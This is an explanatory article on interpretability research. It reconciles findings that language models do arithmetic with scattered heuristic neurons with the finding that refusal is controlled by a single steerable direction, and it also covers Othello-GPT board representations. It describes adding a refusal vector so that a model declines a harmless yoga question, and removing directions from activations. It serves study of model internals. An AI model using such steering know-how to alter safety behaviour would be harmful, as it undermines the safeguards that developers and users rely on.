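# How language models can compute with scattered heuristics and still be steered along a single direction

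## The two findings and the terms needed to compare them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies how neural networks compute their outputs. Researchers measure the numbers inside a trained network, change some of them, and record how the output changes. Much of this work concerns large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the more likely it is to come next. The model adds one token to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

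Two results from this field seem hard to reconcile. In the first, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four openly available language models complete prompts such as "226 – 68 =". They found many separate neurons that each raised the score of the right answer, 158, by a little, and nothing like the column subtraction that children learn at school. For example, one neuron in the model Llama3-8B responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Such a neuron implements a heuristic, which is a simple local rule that responds to one pattern in the input and slightly shifts the output, often but not always correctly. Nikankin and colleagues call the whole mechanism a bag of heuristics because many such rules, in no particular order, combine to produce the answer.

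The other result concerns refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters and found in each a single vector that controls whether the model declines a request. In one test, they asked Gemma 7B, a small model from Google, for three physical health benefits of yoga, and it listed them. When they added the vector to its internal activations, it replied that it could not provide the information because yoga might be dangerous.

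One vector seems to switch on a whole behavior, even though a bag of heuristics has no central step that anyone could disable. Subtraction and refusal are different tasks, and a model may handle them differently. But the vector and the heuristics must interact somewhere, because a chat model that refuses to do a subtraction withholds an answer that its heuristics could have computed. One proposal, the gating view, is that heuristics compute the details of an output while shared representations control which behavior the model expresses.

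### What happens inside the network

A trained network's weights are fixed, but its activations, the numbers it produces while processing an input, change with every prompt. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. At each token position, a transformer carries a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. In a mid-sized model, this vector is several thousand numbers long.

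Each layer makes two additions to it. An attention block brings in information from other token positions, and a feed-forward block, or MLP (for "multi-layer perceptron"), works on one position at a time. The stream after layer $L$ is therefore a sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write in this form:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L} \left( \text{attn}_k + \text{mlp}_k \right)$$

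Here $h_0$ is the vector for the token itself, before any layer has acted on it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into scores for all possible next tokens. (The formula leaves out layer normalization, a rescaling step.)

Layers only add to the stream, so an earlier contribution stays there unless a later layer cancels it by adding its opposite. If a researcher adds a vector at layer 10, that vector is still part of the sum at the last layer, where it can shift the scores directly even if no layer in between has responded to it.

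The MLP's contribution is itself a sum over its units, the neurons:

$$\text{mlp}(h) = \sum_{n} a_n(h)\, v_n$$

The number $a_n(h)$ is the neuron's activity for the current input, and $v_n$ is a fixed vector. When the input matches the neuron's pattern, the neuron adds $v_n$ to the residual stream, and it adds more when the match is stronger. This picture goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which proposed that a neuron's input weights act as a "key" that matches certain patterns in the text, and its output vector acts as a "value" that favors the tokens likely to follow. In the subtraction example, the key matches prompts with a result between 150 and 180, and the value favors the numbers in that range. A value can also hold information for later layers to use, without directly affecting any output token.

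Not every neuron is so easy to read. Many respond strongly to several patterns that have nothing to do with each other, at least as far as people can see. Researchers therefore also look for meaning in directions, which are vectors in the space of activations and need not line up with any single neuron. One popular tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE). Researchers train it to rebuild each activation vector from a large dictionary of directions while using only a few of them at a time:

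$$h \approx z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots \qquad \text{with most } z_i = 0$$

Each dictionary entry $d_i$ is an SAE feature, and many features have a readable meaning, such as a topic or a grammatical role. But the rebuilt vector is only an approximation, and Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features may play no causal part in the model's computation. Even if a feature has a convincing label, researchers need to change the feature and check that the output changes accordingly before concluding that the model uses it.

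### Finding the parts that matter

A circuit is the subset of a model's components and connections that accounts for most of a given behavior. Researchers find circuits mainly by interfering with the model while it runs.

Ablation means removing a component's contribution to see what depends on it. The crudest way is to set the component's output to zero. But the component may never normally produce zero, so researchers often substitute its average output over many inputs. This removes whatever was specific to the current prompt and leaves the rest of the network with a typical value.

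Activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another, is more selective. For example, Nikankin and colleagues ran a model on "226 – 68 =" and replaced one component's output with its output for a different prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If the probability of 158 drops or that of 38 rises, the component carries information about which calculation the model is doing. If nothing changes, the component is probably irrelevant to this task, or another component does the same job.

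To check a whole circuit, researchers neutralize everything outside it and measure how much of the behavior survives. The result is the circuit's faithfulness:

$$F = \frac{P_{\text{circuit}} - P_{\text{nothing}}}{P_{\text{full}} - P_{\text{nothing}}}$$

$P$ is a measure of performance, such as the score of the correct answer. It is measured under three conditions: with only the circuit working normally, with every component neutralized, and with the model intact. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the full model. Real circuits usually fall below 1. Barez and colleagues write that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 percent of the variation in a behavior, because models often have several redundant routes to the same output.

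Redundancy also makes ablation results easy to misread. If removing a component changes the output little, the component may still have contributed to the original output, with other components compensating once it was removed.

### Measuring, adding and removing a direction

The refusal vector comes from a general recipe, and the recipe is easier to follow with a subject like film reviews. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, applied it to GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of models that are small and old by current standards. They wrote short reviews from a template in which only an adjective and a verb changed. Half of the reviews used positive words such as "incredible" and half used negative ones such as "horrible". They recorded the residual stream at the adjectives, averaged each group, and subtracted one average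 from the other:

$$r = \text{mean}(h \text{ on set } A) - \text{mean}(h \text{ on set } B)$$

Set $A$ holds the positive examples and set $B$ holds the negative ones. The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common, such as films as a topic, and leaves the average difference between them. That difference should be mostly sentiment if the sets differ in nothing else.

Dividing $r$ by its own length gives $\hat{r}$, a vector of length 1 that points the same way. The dot product $h \cdot \hat{r}$ is then a single number for how far an activation extends along the direction. Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

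$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha r$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the other way. Removal, or directional ablation, takes out the activation's extent along the direction and leaves everything else alone:

$$h \rightarrow h - (h \cdot \hat{r})\,\hat{r}$$

For example, in two dimensions, let $h = (3, 4)$ and $r = (2, 0)$, so that $\hat{r} = (1, 0)$. The activation $h$ has a component of 3 along $\hat{r}$. Removing that component gives $(0, 4)$, and steering $h$ with $\alpha = -2$ gives $(-1, 4)$. Neither operation changes the second coordinate.

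Both operations worked on sentiment. Tigges and colleagues started from a very positive film review and added larger and larger negative multiples of their direction. The model's continuations grew steadily more negative and stayed mostly coherent. Removing the direction while a model classified real one-sentence reviews eliminated 76 percent of its above-chance accuracy. Nearly half of that loss came from removing the direction only at the commas. Commas express no sentiment themselves, but the models had collected the sentiment of the preceding words there.

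The direction clearly matters, but we shouldn't assume it captures everything the model represents about sentiment. In another test, Tigges and colleagues swapped the values that positive and negative reviews had along a direction and counted how often this flipped the model's verdict. A random direction flipped it in under 1 percent of cases, the difference of means in 17 percent, and a direction they had optimized for the purpose in 54 percent. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) addresses the same concern by separating a shared sentiment direction from further structure that varies with how a text uses sentiment. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that a direction that steers refusal need not be the only way the model represents it.

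### A toy network with a gate

A small invented network shows how scattered heuristics and a single controlling direction can coexist. It has three detectors, each of which fires on a different kind of prompt that the network should decline. Any one of them can raise a shared value $g$ from 0 to 1. The network also has three task neurons, which match the current input with strengths 1.0, 0.8 and 1.2. Their outputs add up to a score for answering. A separate score is for declining, and the network takes whichever action scores higher.

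In the gating version of this network, each task neuron outputs $\max(0, \text{strength} - 3g)$ and the decline score is $2g$. When no detector fires, $g$ is 0 and the answer wins by 3.0 to 0. When a detector fires, $g$ is 1, and a neuron needs a strength above 3 to output more than zero. None of the three neurons is that strong, so declining wins by 2 to 0. It wins only because $g$ also reduces the neurons' outputs to zero, since a decline score of 2 would lose to their usual 3.0.

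Now suppose two researchers study this network. One removes task neurons while $g$ is 0. Without the strongest neuron, the answer still wins by 1.8 to 0, so this researcher reports that the skill is spread over several small contributors, none essential. The other adds to $g$, sees the network decline an ordinary prompt, and reports that one direction controls refusal. Both reports are correct. The detectors are also small rules, and if two fire on the same prompt, removing one leaves $g$ at 1. Scattered heuristics can therefore operate both upstream and downstream of a single shared value.

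This shows that the two findings are compatible, but not that real models work this way, because a network with no gate can behave the same. In the output-push version, the task neurons do not depend on $g$, and the decline score is $4g$. When $g$ is 0, the answer scores 3.0 and declining scores 0, as before. When $g$ is 1, the neurons still compute the answer at full strength, so it still scores 3.0, but declining scores 4.

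| What the researcher does | Gating version (answer to decline) | Output-push version (answer to decline) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves $g$ at 0 | 3.0 to 0 | 3.0 to 0 |
| Leaves $g$ at 0 and removes the strongest neuron | 1.8 to 0 | 1.8 to 0 |
| Sets $g$ to 1 | 0 to 2 | 3.0 to 4 |
| Sets $g$ to 1 and patches in the neurons' outputs from a run with $g$ at 0 | 3.0 to 2 | 3.0 to 4 |
| Sets $g$ to 1 and cuts the link from $g$ to the decline score | 0 to 0 | 3.0 to 0 |

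The two networks do the same thing in each of the top three rows, and comparing their exact scores would not reliably distinguish them. A language model's output probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If the push were $5g$ instead of $4g$, declining would win by 2 in both networks, and their probabilities would match in all three rows. We therefore can't tell from behavior alone whether a network uses a gate or a push.

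The networks give different results in the bottom two rows, where the researcher changes their internals. Restoring the neurons' outputs brings the answer back if a gate had silenced them, but has no effect if they were never silenced. Cutting the link to the decline score brings the answer back only in the network where the neurons kept computing it.

This problem is even wider in real steering experiments. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that, for someone who works at a single layer, infinitely many directions have equivalent effects on behavior. A model's output barely responds to changes along a great many directions, so adding any of these to a steering vector makes no visible difference. A vector that works is therefore weak evidence about what the model itself represents. Researchers can narrow the possibilities by taking measurements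 inside the network during steering. For example, *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) traces which components carry the effect of a refusal vector.

### Three readings of a steering result

Under the gating view, steering changes which computation runs. At some layer before the output, the neurons that would have produced the ordinary answer should become inactive, or a different set should become active. Returning these neurons to their normal activity should largely restore the ordinary behavior.

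The output push is the rival reading, in which steering favors certain output words without changing which computation runs. If this reading is right, the task neurons should stay as active as before, and the ordinary answer should remain readable in the residual stream until the layers where something outweighs it. Something similar happens in models without steering. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) examines models that miscount the letters in a word. A simple classifier can read the correct count from the residual stream, but a small number of late MLP and attention components lower its probability, and the model outputs a wrong number. This shows that a network can contain the right answer and still output a wrong one. The parallel is imperfect because the model's own layers suppress the answer, and a classifier's success does not prove that the model uses the count.

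The yoga reply fits a gate and a push equally well, which shows how hard it is to choose between them from the text alone. The refusal included a warning that poses could strain the body and a call for proper guidance. A vector computed from unrelated prompts contains nothing about yoga poses, so other parts of the model must have supplied these details. The vector may have acted as a gate that selected refusal and left heuristics to fill in the details, or as a push that only favored the opening words "I am unable", after which ordinary next-token prediction would produce a plausible reason.

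The third possibility is a state write, in which the edit changes a stored value that later computation uses according to its meaning. Suppose a model keeps a running count of apples, which stands at 4, and a researcher changes the stored value to 5 without changing the text. If the next instruction is to add three, the model should answer 8. If the next instruction is to double the count, it should answer 10. A push toward the word "8" would favor 8 in both cases, and a gate that shut off arithmetic would yield no total in either. A researcher can therefore recognize a state write by keeping the edit fixed, changing the operation that follows, and checking whether the output changes as that operation requires.

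Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) propose this test in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They grade evidence by how strong a claim it supports. An edit at the very end of the network that changes the answer shows a direct effect on the output. An earlier edit that changes behavior shows that later computation responds to it in some way. Only the swapped operation shows that the model uses the edited value as a state. An early edit with a visible effect isn't enough to establish a gate either, because an added vector can persist in the residual stream to the last layer, so researchers must also check how the task neurons responded.

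The three readings can overlap. The gating version of the toy network raises the decline score as well as silencing the neurons, so it includes a small push, and a gate is in a sense a very simple stored value. A state write differs from the other two because later operations use the value as an input and give different, predictable results for different values. Testing for this requires a known rule, such as addition, that determines what each operation should produce. Refusal and sentiment have no such rule, so experiments on behaviors like these can most readily show whether the ordinary computation stopped or continued but was outscored.

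## Arithmetic: many small rules that add up to an answer

Nikankin and colleagues found a bag of heuristics in four models: Meta's Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, and the older and weaker Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. None had extra training on arithmetic. Each prompt had four tokens: a number, an operator (+, −, × or ÷), a second number and an equals sign. Both numbers were between 0 and 300, and the researchers kept only problems whose answer is a single token, which in Llama3-8B covers whole numbers up to 1,000. The model therefore had to produce the entire answer in one step, without written working.

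Llama3-8B solves 97 percent of the additions, 96 percent of the subtractions, 92 percent of the divisions and 84 percent of the multiplications. Pythia-6.9B solves 30 percent of the additions and only 4 percent of the subtractions. To study how the models reach correct answers, the researchers looked for each model's circuit using only problems that model gets right.

### From the whole model to 200 neurons per layer

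They began by patching one component at a time. An attention block consists of several heads that work separately, and few of them turned out to matter. Six heads are enough for addition, subtraction and division in Llama3-8B, though multiplication needs 20. Three heads are used for all four operators. One copies the first number to the position of the equals sign, one copies the second number, and one copies the operator. *All for One* (2025) likewise found that Llama3-8B moves the two numbers to the last position in layers 15 and 16, and that it keeps 95 percent of its accuracy with nearly 60 heads removed.

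The MLPs matter more. The first one adds numerical details to each number at its own position. For instance, one of its neurons responds to numbers that end in 8. The MLPs in the middle and late layers then build up the answer at the equals sign. From about layer 16 of 32 onward, a simple classifier can extract the correct answer at that position, but at no other. This circuit of a few heads and the MLPs has a faithfulness of 0.96, averaged over the four operators.

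Nikankin and colleagues then measured the neurons one by one. For each operator, they kept the 200 most important neurons (about 1.5 percent) in each of 16 middle and late layers, 3,200 in total, and set the others to their average activity. The circuit still reproduced most of the model's performance. Outside arithmetic, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 200 neurons almost fully explain how Llama 3.1 8B matches a verb to a singular or plural subject.

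### How small rules single out 158

Most of the 3,200 neurons follow rules that a person can recognize. Some respond when a number or the result lies in a certain range. Others respond to a remainder, such as "even" or "2 more than a multiple of 5", or to a digit in a certain place. Still others respond when the two numbers are equal, and in subtraction these neurons raise the score of 0.

The problem "226 – 68 =" shows how such rules can add up to an answer. The four rules below are of types that Nikankin and colleagues found, but the scores are invented. Each rule gives one point to every number it favors.

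| Rule | 158 | 156 | 168 | 258 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result lies between 150 and 180 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result is even | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result has a 5 in the tens place | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Result ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The only number that all four rules boost is 158, though no single rule identifies it. Without the range rule, 158 would tie with 258 unless another rule, such as one for results between 100 and 200, broke the tie. The real model has far more rules, and they contribute unequal amounts.

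Some neurons respond to only one of the two numbers, for example when the first is even, as 226 is. Little can be inferred about the result from one number alone. The vectors these neurons add often contain information for later layers instead of raising the scores of particular answers.

To label the neurons, the researchers compared each one with each candidate rule. For a rule that covers 1,000 problems, they took the 1,000 problems on which the neuron was most active and checked whether the rule covered at least 60 percent of them. For rules that favor answers directly, they also considered how much the neuron raised the correct answer. This procedure gave 91 percent of the important neurons at least one label. That is a high share, but the match can be loose, and the researchers drew up their long list of candidate rules after looking at the neurons. A label describes roughly when a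 neuron responds and may miss what it does in the remaining cases.

### Removing the rules

If the labels are right, removing a rule's neurons should mainly lower accuracy on the problems to which the rule applies. Nikankin and colleagues set all of a rule's neurons to zero and tested the model on 100 problems that the rule covers and 100 that it doesn't. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 percent, on the covered problems, and generally fell less on the others. The model still solved most of the covered problems because several unrelated rules support each answer and some neurons fail to respond to problems that their rule should cover.

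In a second experiment, the researchers chose which neurons to remove separately for each problem. For "226 – 68 =", they would remove neurons whose rules fit 226, 68 or 158. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules didn't fit. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

The second result is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers used the correct answer to choose the neurons, and many of the labels depend on which answers a neuron raises. Removing neurons that favor 158 is bound to make that answer less likely. The experiment establishes that the answer depends on many scattered contributions, which one can find from the numbers in the problem. It is weaker evidence that the rules, as people describe them, are the whole computation.

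To study the mechanism's mistakes, Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B solves with 50 that it gets wrong. Slightly more heuristic neurons fitted the failed problems, but together these neurons did a little less to promote the correct answer. The errors therefore don't seem to come from too few rules applying. They conclude that steering is unlikely to improve arithmetic, and that better arithmetic may require changes to training or architecture. This makes sense if the errors come from many weak contributions, because steering would then have no single value to correct.

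The researchers checked whether the heuristics had replaced a cleaner method that the model used earlier in training. They examined published versions of Pythia-6.9B from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic performance, to the final step, 143,000. The final heuristics appeared gradually. At each stage, the neurons that would survive to the end accounted for 79 percent of the heuristics' contribution on average, and removing the neurons whose heuristics fitted a problem greatly reduced accuracy. The researchers found no sign of an earlier algorithm. However, Pythia-6.9B never becomes good at subtraction, so a model that masters arithmetic could develop differently.

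### What selects the neurons for an operation

The same two numbers need different answers after a plus sign and a minus sign, so something must change which neurons contribute. Nikankin and colleagues report that about 45 percent of the important neurons are unique to each operator, but this overstates the separation. The figure is based on an average overlap of 54 percent, which is the number of neurons two operators share divided by the number important to at least one of them. At that overlap, two operators with 3,200 important neurons each would share about 2,240, or 70 percent of each set, so most of the important neurons in a typical pair serve both operations.

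The operator can influence all of the heuristics, because an attention head in layer 2 copies it to the position where they operate. A neuron's key can match "minus" as part of its pattern, just as it matches a range of numbers, so a separate switch isn't necessary.

Word problems make the selection easier to study because the model has to infer the operation. In *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3 8B short stories about, for example, someone buying or eating some items. They found that the inferred operation reaches the last position at layers 13 and 14, before the numbers reach it at layers 15 and 16. The MLPs start computing the answer at about layer 18.

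This order let them transfer an operation without its numbers. They took the activation at the last position from a problem whose solution is 5 + 3 and put it into one whose solution is 11 – 7. At layer 14, this raised the probability of 18, which is 11 + 7. One layer later, the transferred activation also contained the numbers, and the output moved toward 8. In another version, the source problem used letters instead of numbers and called for x – y. Transferring its activation into a 5 + 3 problem made 2 more likely than 8, even when the two problems told unrelated stories.

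This is good evidence for part of the gating view, that a representation formed before the calculation determines which operation the later layers perform. The representation does more than turn a calculation on or off, because the result also depends on the numbers already in the problem, as expected of a state write. But Cheng and colleagues replaced the model's whole activation vector at that position, so the experiment doesn't show that a single direction encodes the operation. They also didn't record which heuristic neurons became active or inactive after the transfer. The operation plausibly selects among the neurons that Nikankin and colleagues identified, but this still needs a direct test.

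### The same calculation in symbols, words and code

If an operation inferred from a story can control the calculation, the same neurons may carry it out in every format. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) compares arithmetic written as plain symbols, word problems and Python code in three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The models' accuracy depended heavily on the format. On one set of multiplications, the largest model solved 97 percent in Python, 75 percent in symbols and 65 percent in word problems.

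The researchers ranked the neurons separately for each of the three formats and looked for those near the top of every list. The overlap was highest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and declined further down the lists, as one would expect if a common core works alongside format-specific neurons. For addition and subtraction, nearly all of the performance remained when the researchers neutralized every neuron from layer 16 onward except a shared set drawn from the top 100 to 500 per layer. Removing the shared set quickly destroyed performance, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. The researchers did not alter the attention heads, which probably differ more between formats. They note that the heads *All for One* identified for plain sums don't suffice for word problems or code.

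They also tried to repair mistakes. If the model solved a problem in Python but failed it in symbols, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. With shared sets from the top 50 or so neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97 percent of failed additions and subtractions, and 80 to 85 percent of failed multiplications. Copying activations from random neurons corrected almost none.

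Naganna and colleagues infer that the model failed because the shared neurons had the wrong activity, not because it used a different circuit. The repair is weaker evidence for this than the percentages make it seem. Both runs had the same two numbers, so the successful run's neurons already favored the correct answer, and copying their activity may have just supplied that answer. The experiment shows that the shared neurons can determine the output in either format, but not what went wrong in the failed run before the answer formed.

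The labels were also less consistent across formats than the neurons were. On average, only 31 percent of the shared neurons received exactly the same rule-type labels in all three formats, although the partial overlap was well above chance.

In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same 2,000 additions and subtractions in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words, such as "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". The median accuracy was 87 percent in digits, 36 percent in English, 18 percent in Spanish and 7 percent in Italian. For each format, they identified the 1 percent of neurons that contributed most to the model's answers. The overlap with the set for digits fell in the same order, from 0.145 for English to 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. An overlap of 0.145 means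 that the two sets share about a quarter of their neurons.

These low numbers seem to conflict with the common core that Naganna and colleagues found, but that group identified neurons from correct answers only, whereas de Varda and colleagues included the many wrong ones. On individual problems, de Varda and colleagues found that the models nearly always failed if the neurons for digits contributed little. If these neurons contributed a lot, success was more likely but far from certain. So the shared neurons seem close to necessary for a correct answer, and the model often fails to use them when the numbers are written as words. This is a correlation, although patching confirmed that the neurons' causal effect on a problem also predicts whether the model solves it.

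### Do the rules follow a geometry of numbers?

A list of rules leaves open what the neurons read. A neuron that responds to results between 150 and 180 needs some information about the result, and a rival account describes where this might come from. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on sums of numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number $a$ by its size together with its position on several circles:

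$$a, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

Each circle works like a dial with $T$ marks. The dial with 10 marks gives the last digit, and the dial with 2 marks shows whether the number is even or odd. A line and a circle together make a helix, so the researchers call the whole shape a generalized helix. Adding a number means turning each dial forward by that many marks. On the dial with 10 marks, moving 8 marks forward from 6 leads to 4, the last digit of 14. This method is called the Clock algorithm.

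The evidence for the helix itself is strong. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced GPT-J's representation of the first number with one built from this formula, they recovered most of the effect of patching in the original activation. They also found that the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and that those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer.

It is less clear how the model turns the dials. The natural method would use identities such as $\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$, but the researchers could not find this step in the network. They say the Clock may be one method among several, particularly in Llama3.1-8B, where the helix for the sum had a weaker effect. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) argues that models can learn similar number representations but fundamentally different functional structures, so two models that represent numbers alike may still compute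 with them differently.

Much of the conflict with the heuristics disappears at the level of single neurons. In GPT-J, the input to an important neuron rises and falls in waves as the two numbers and their sum increase. A wave with period 2 that peaks at even sums is a parity rule. A wave with period 100 changes slowly, so over small numbers it can look like a range rule. When Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the neurons' inputs with waves fitted to those inputs, the model kept about 75 percent of the performance it had with the real inputs.

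In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 by ordinary addition, and later converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents months on a circle and might have moved six places around it. It handles weekdays and hours in the same way.

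The researchers traced the addition step to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of the neurons in that layer's MLP. Without them, accuracy on plain addition fell from 95 to 24 percent. When they were the only neurons left working in that MLP, accuracy was still 86 percent. The neurons form groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group adds vectors that together point to the sum's position on a dial with that many marks. For 18 + 4, the dial with 20 marks shows 2, so the sum could be 2, 22, 42 and so on. The larger dials determine which of these is correct.

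Small dials help because neighboring numbers are hard to tell apart on large ones. On a dial with 100 marks, 21 and 22 are only 3.6 degrees apart, but on a dial with two marks they are on opposite sides. The period-2 group applies a simple parity rule as part of a coordinated system, and it has just two neurons, one for odd sums and one for even sums. When Feucht and colleagues switched off both neurons, some of the probability moved to neighboring answers of the wrong parity.

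They also found a way the two inputs can combine. Neurons in Llama models multiply two signals to set their activity. In most of the 28 neurons, one signal depends mainly on the starting month or hour and the other on how far to move. Multiplying them could supply the products that the trigonometric identities need. On plain addition, however, both signals depend on both numbers, so the explanation is incomplete.

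The sum behaves like a stored value. When the researchers copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, along a small set of directions, the model tended to answer "February" rather than "14". Copying the sum from a month question into an addition prompt produced the number, occasionally with 100 added. This worked even for some month questions that the model had answered wrongly. For "twenty months after October", it had often computed 30 correctly but failed to convert it to a month. The same value led to a month in one task and a number in the other, so a push toward a fixed output word can't explain these results.

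The geometry complements the heuristics by describing much of what the neurons read and write, while the heuristics describe when individual neurons respond. It also suggests that the rules are related, since different neurons in layer 18 handle different periods and their outputs fit together. Whether rules organized this way count as an algorithm depends partly on the definition. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) also describes separate groups of neurons that handle separate digits of the answer. This overlaps with both the geometry and the heuristics, because a dial with 10 marks tracks the last digit and many of the heuristics concern a digit in a particular place.

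The 28 neurons that Feucht and colleagues report and the 3,200 that Nikankin and colleagues report may belong to different stages. A small group in layer 18 could compute the sum, and hundreds of neurons in later layers could use it to raise the matching answers. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 is in layer 24, late enough to use a result computed in earlier layers. In the 8-billion-parameter model of Naganna and colleagues, most of the labels for shared addition neurons also describe the result rather than the two numbers being added. If this interpretation is right, much of the scatter would be in the step from a computed result to an output word. The evidence comes mainly from addition, and mostly from models that store a number such as 158 as one token, so the interpretation may not hold for multiplication or for models that process one digit at a time. A direct test would be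 to change the stored sum at layer 18 and record whether the later neurons respond to the new result or still respond to the numbers in the prompt.

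## Othello-GPT: scattered rules that fill in an editable board

Researchers have already edited a stored value in a much smaller network, Othello-GPT, and checked how later layers respond. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. It is a transformer with 8 layers and 25 million parameters, about 1/300 as many as Llama3-8B.

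In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. The game starts with four discs in the center. A move is legal if the new disc and another disc of the same color enclose a straight line of the opponent's discs, whether horizontal, vertical or diagonal. The enclosed discs then change color. A single move can affect squares several places away, and a disc may change color many times during a game.

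Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data contained only lists of moves, such as "D3, E3", with no board, rules or reward for winning. Since the next move is random, the best possible prediction gives every legal move the same probability and every illegal move none. The network comes close to this, and its top prediction is illegal in about 1 in 10,000 cases.

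### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues tested whether the network represents the board by training probes, small classifiers that use the network's activations to predict whether each square is black, white or empty. A linear probe only measures how far an activation extends along certain directions. Linear probes got about 20 percent of squares wrong, while probes with an extra layer got as few as 1.7 percent wrong. The network therefore seemed to store the board in a form more complicated than directions.

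*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. This is convenient because the network predicts moves for both players, and the same rules apply to each. Linear probes trained to label squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" reached 99 percent accuracy by the middle layers. Linear probes for black and white had failed because the direction for "mine" means black on one move and white on the next.

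The probes supply three directions for each square, or 192 in total. Nanda and colleagues edited the board by adding one of these directions to the residual stream at every layer. In 1,000 test positions, they changed the color of one disc and compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the edited board. The edit reduced the average number of errors, counting both missing legal moves and included illegal ones, from 2.72 to 0.10.

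This result passes the test for a state write, because the same edit should have different effects in different positions. Suppose B4 is empty, C4 is "yours" and D4 is "mine". The current player can play B4, which encloses C4. Changing C4 to "mine" removes that reason for allowing B4. But if D4 is "yours" and E4 is empty, the same change makes E4 a legal move. A push toward fixed squares would favor the same moves in both positions, so it couldn't match the edited board this closely across 1,000 positions.

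Adding the direction at every layer is a heavy-handed intervention that makes it harder to tell which layers use the board. In an earlier write-up, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda reports that a single edit after layer 4 also worked in several examples, though imperfectly and with some tuning.

Later work confirms that each square has its own editable value. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) edited several squares at once and still found almost no errors, though they chose the best edit strengths separately for each test case. They also showed that the 192 directions can be rebuilt from a smaller set of vectors for squares and colors. Neighboring squares tend to have similar vectors. They don't claim that the network combines squares and colors in this way.

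Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tested whether the network keeps a second copy of the board. They trained a probe for each square after layer 5, removed the directions it used, and trained a new probe on what remained. Accuracy dropped from 99.4 to 33 percent, no better than guessing among three options. The network therefore seems to have only one linear representation of each square at that point.

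However, the board a network learns may depend on its training. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven language models trained on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, also learned the board's layout. But *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes an experiment by Vafa and colleagues on a version of Othello-GPT trained on real championship games. That network sometimes predicted a move after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. Replacing even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones made most of its games invalid.

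### Rules that fill in the board

The probe results reveal little about how the network computes the board. In 2024, a small team tried to reverse-engineer this step, starting with the easiest part, which squares are empty. A square is empty until someone plays on it, and it never becomes empty again. According to the team's note *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, attention heads in the first layer pass along information about which squares have been played. Nanda and colleagues likewise found that a probe can distinguish empty from occupied squares with 98.9 percent accuracy right after the first attention block.

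Colors are harder to work out because they depend on every capture so far. A second note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces one decision to a single neuron, number 421 in layer 1 (layers are numbered from 0 to 7). The neuron implements this rule: if A4 was just played, and B4 and C4 are occupied, shift B4, C4 and D4 toward "yours".

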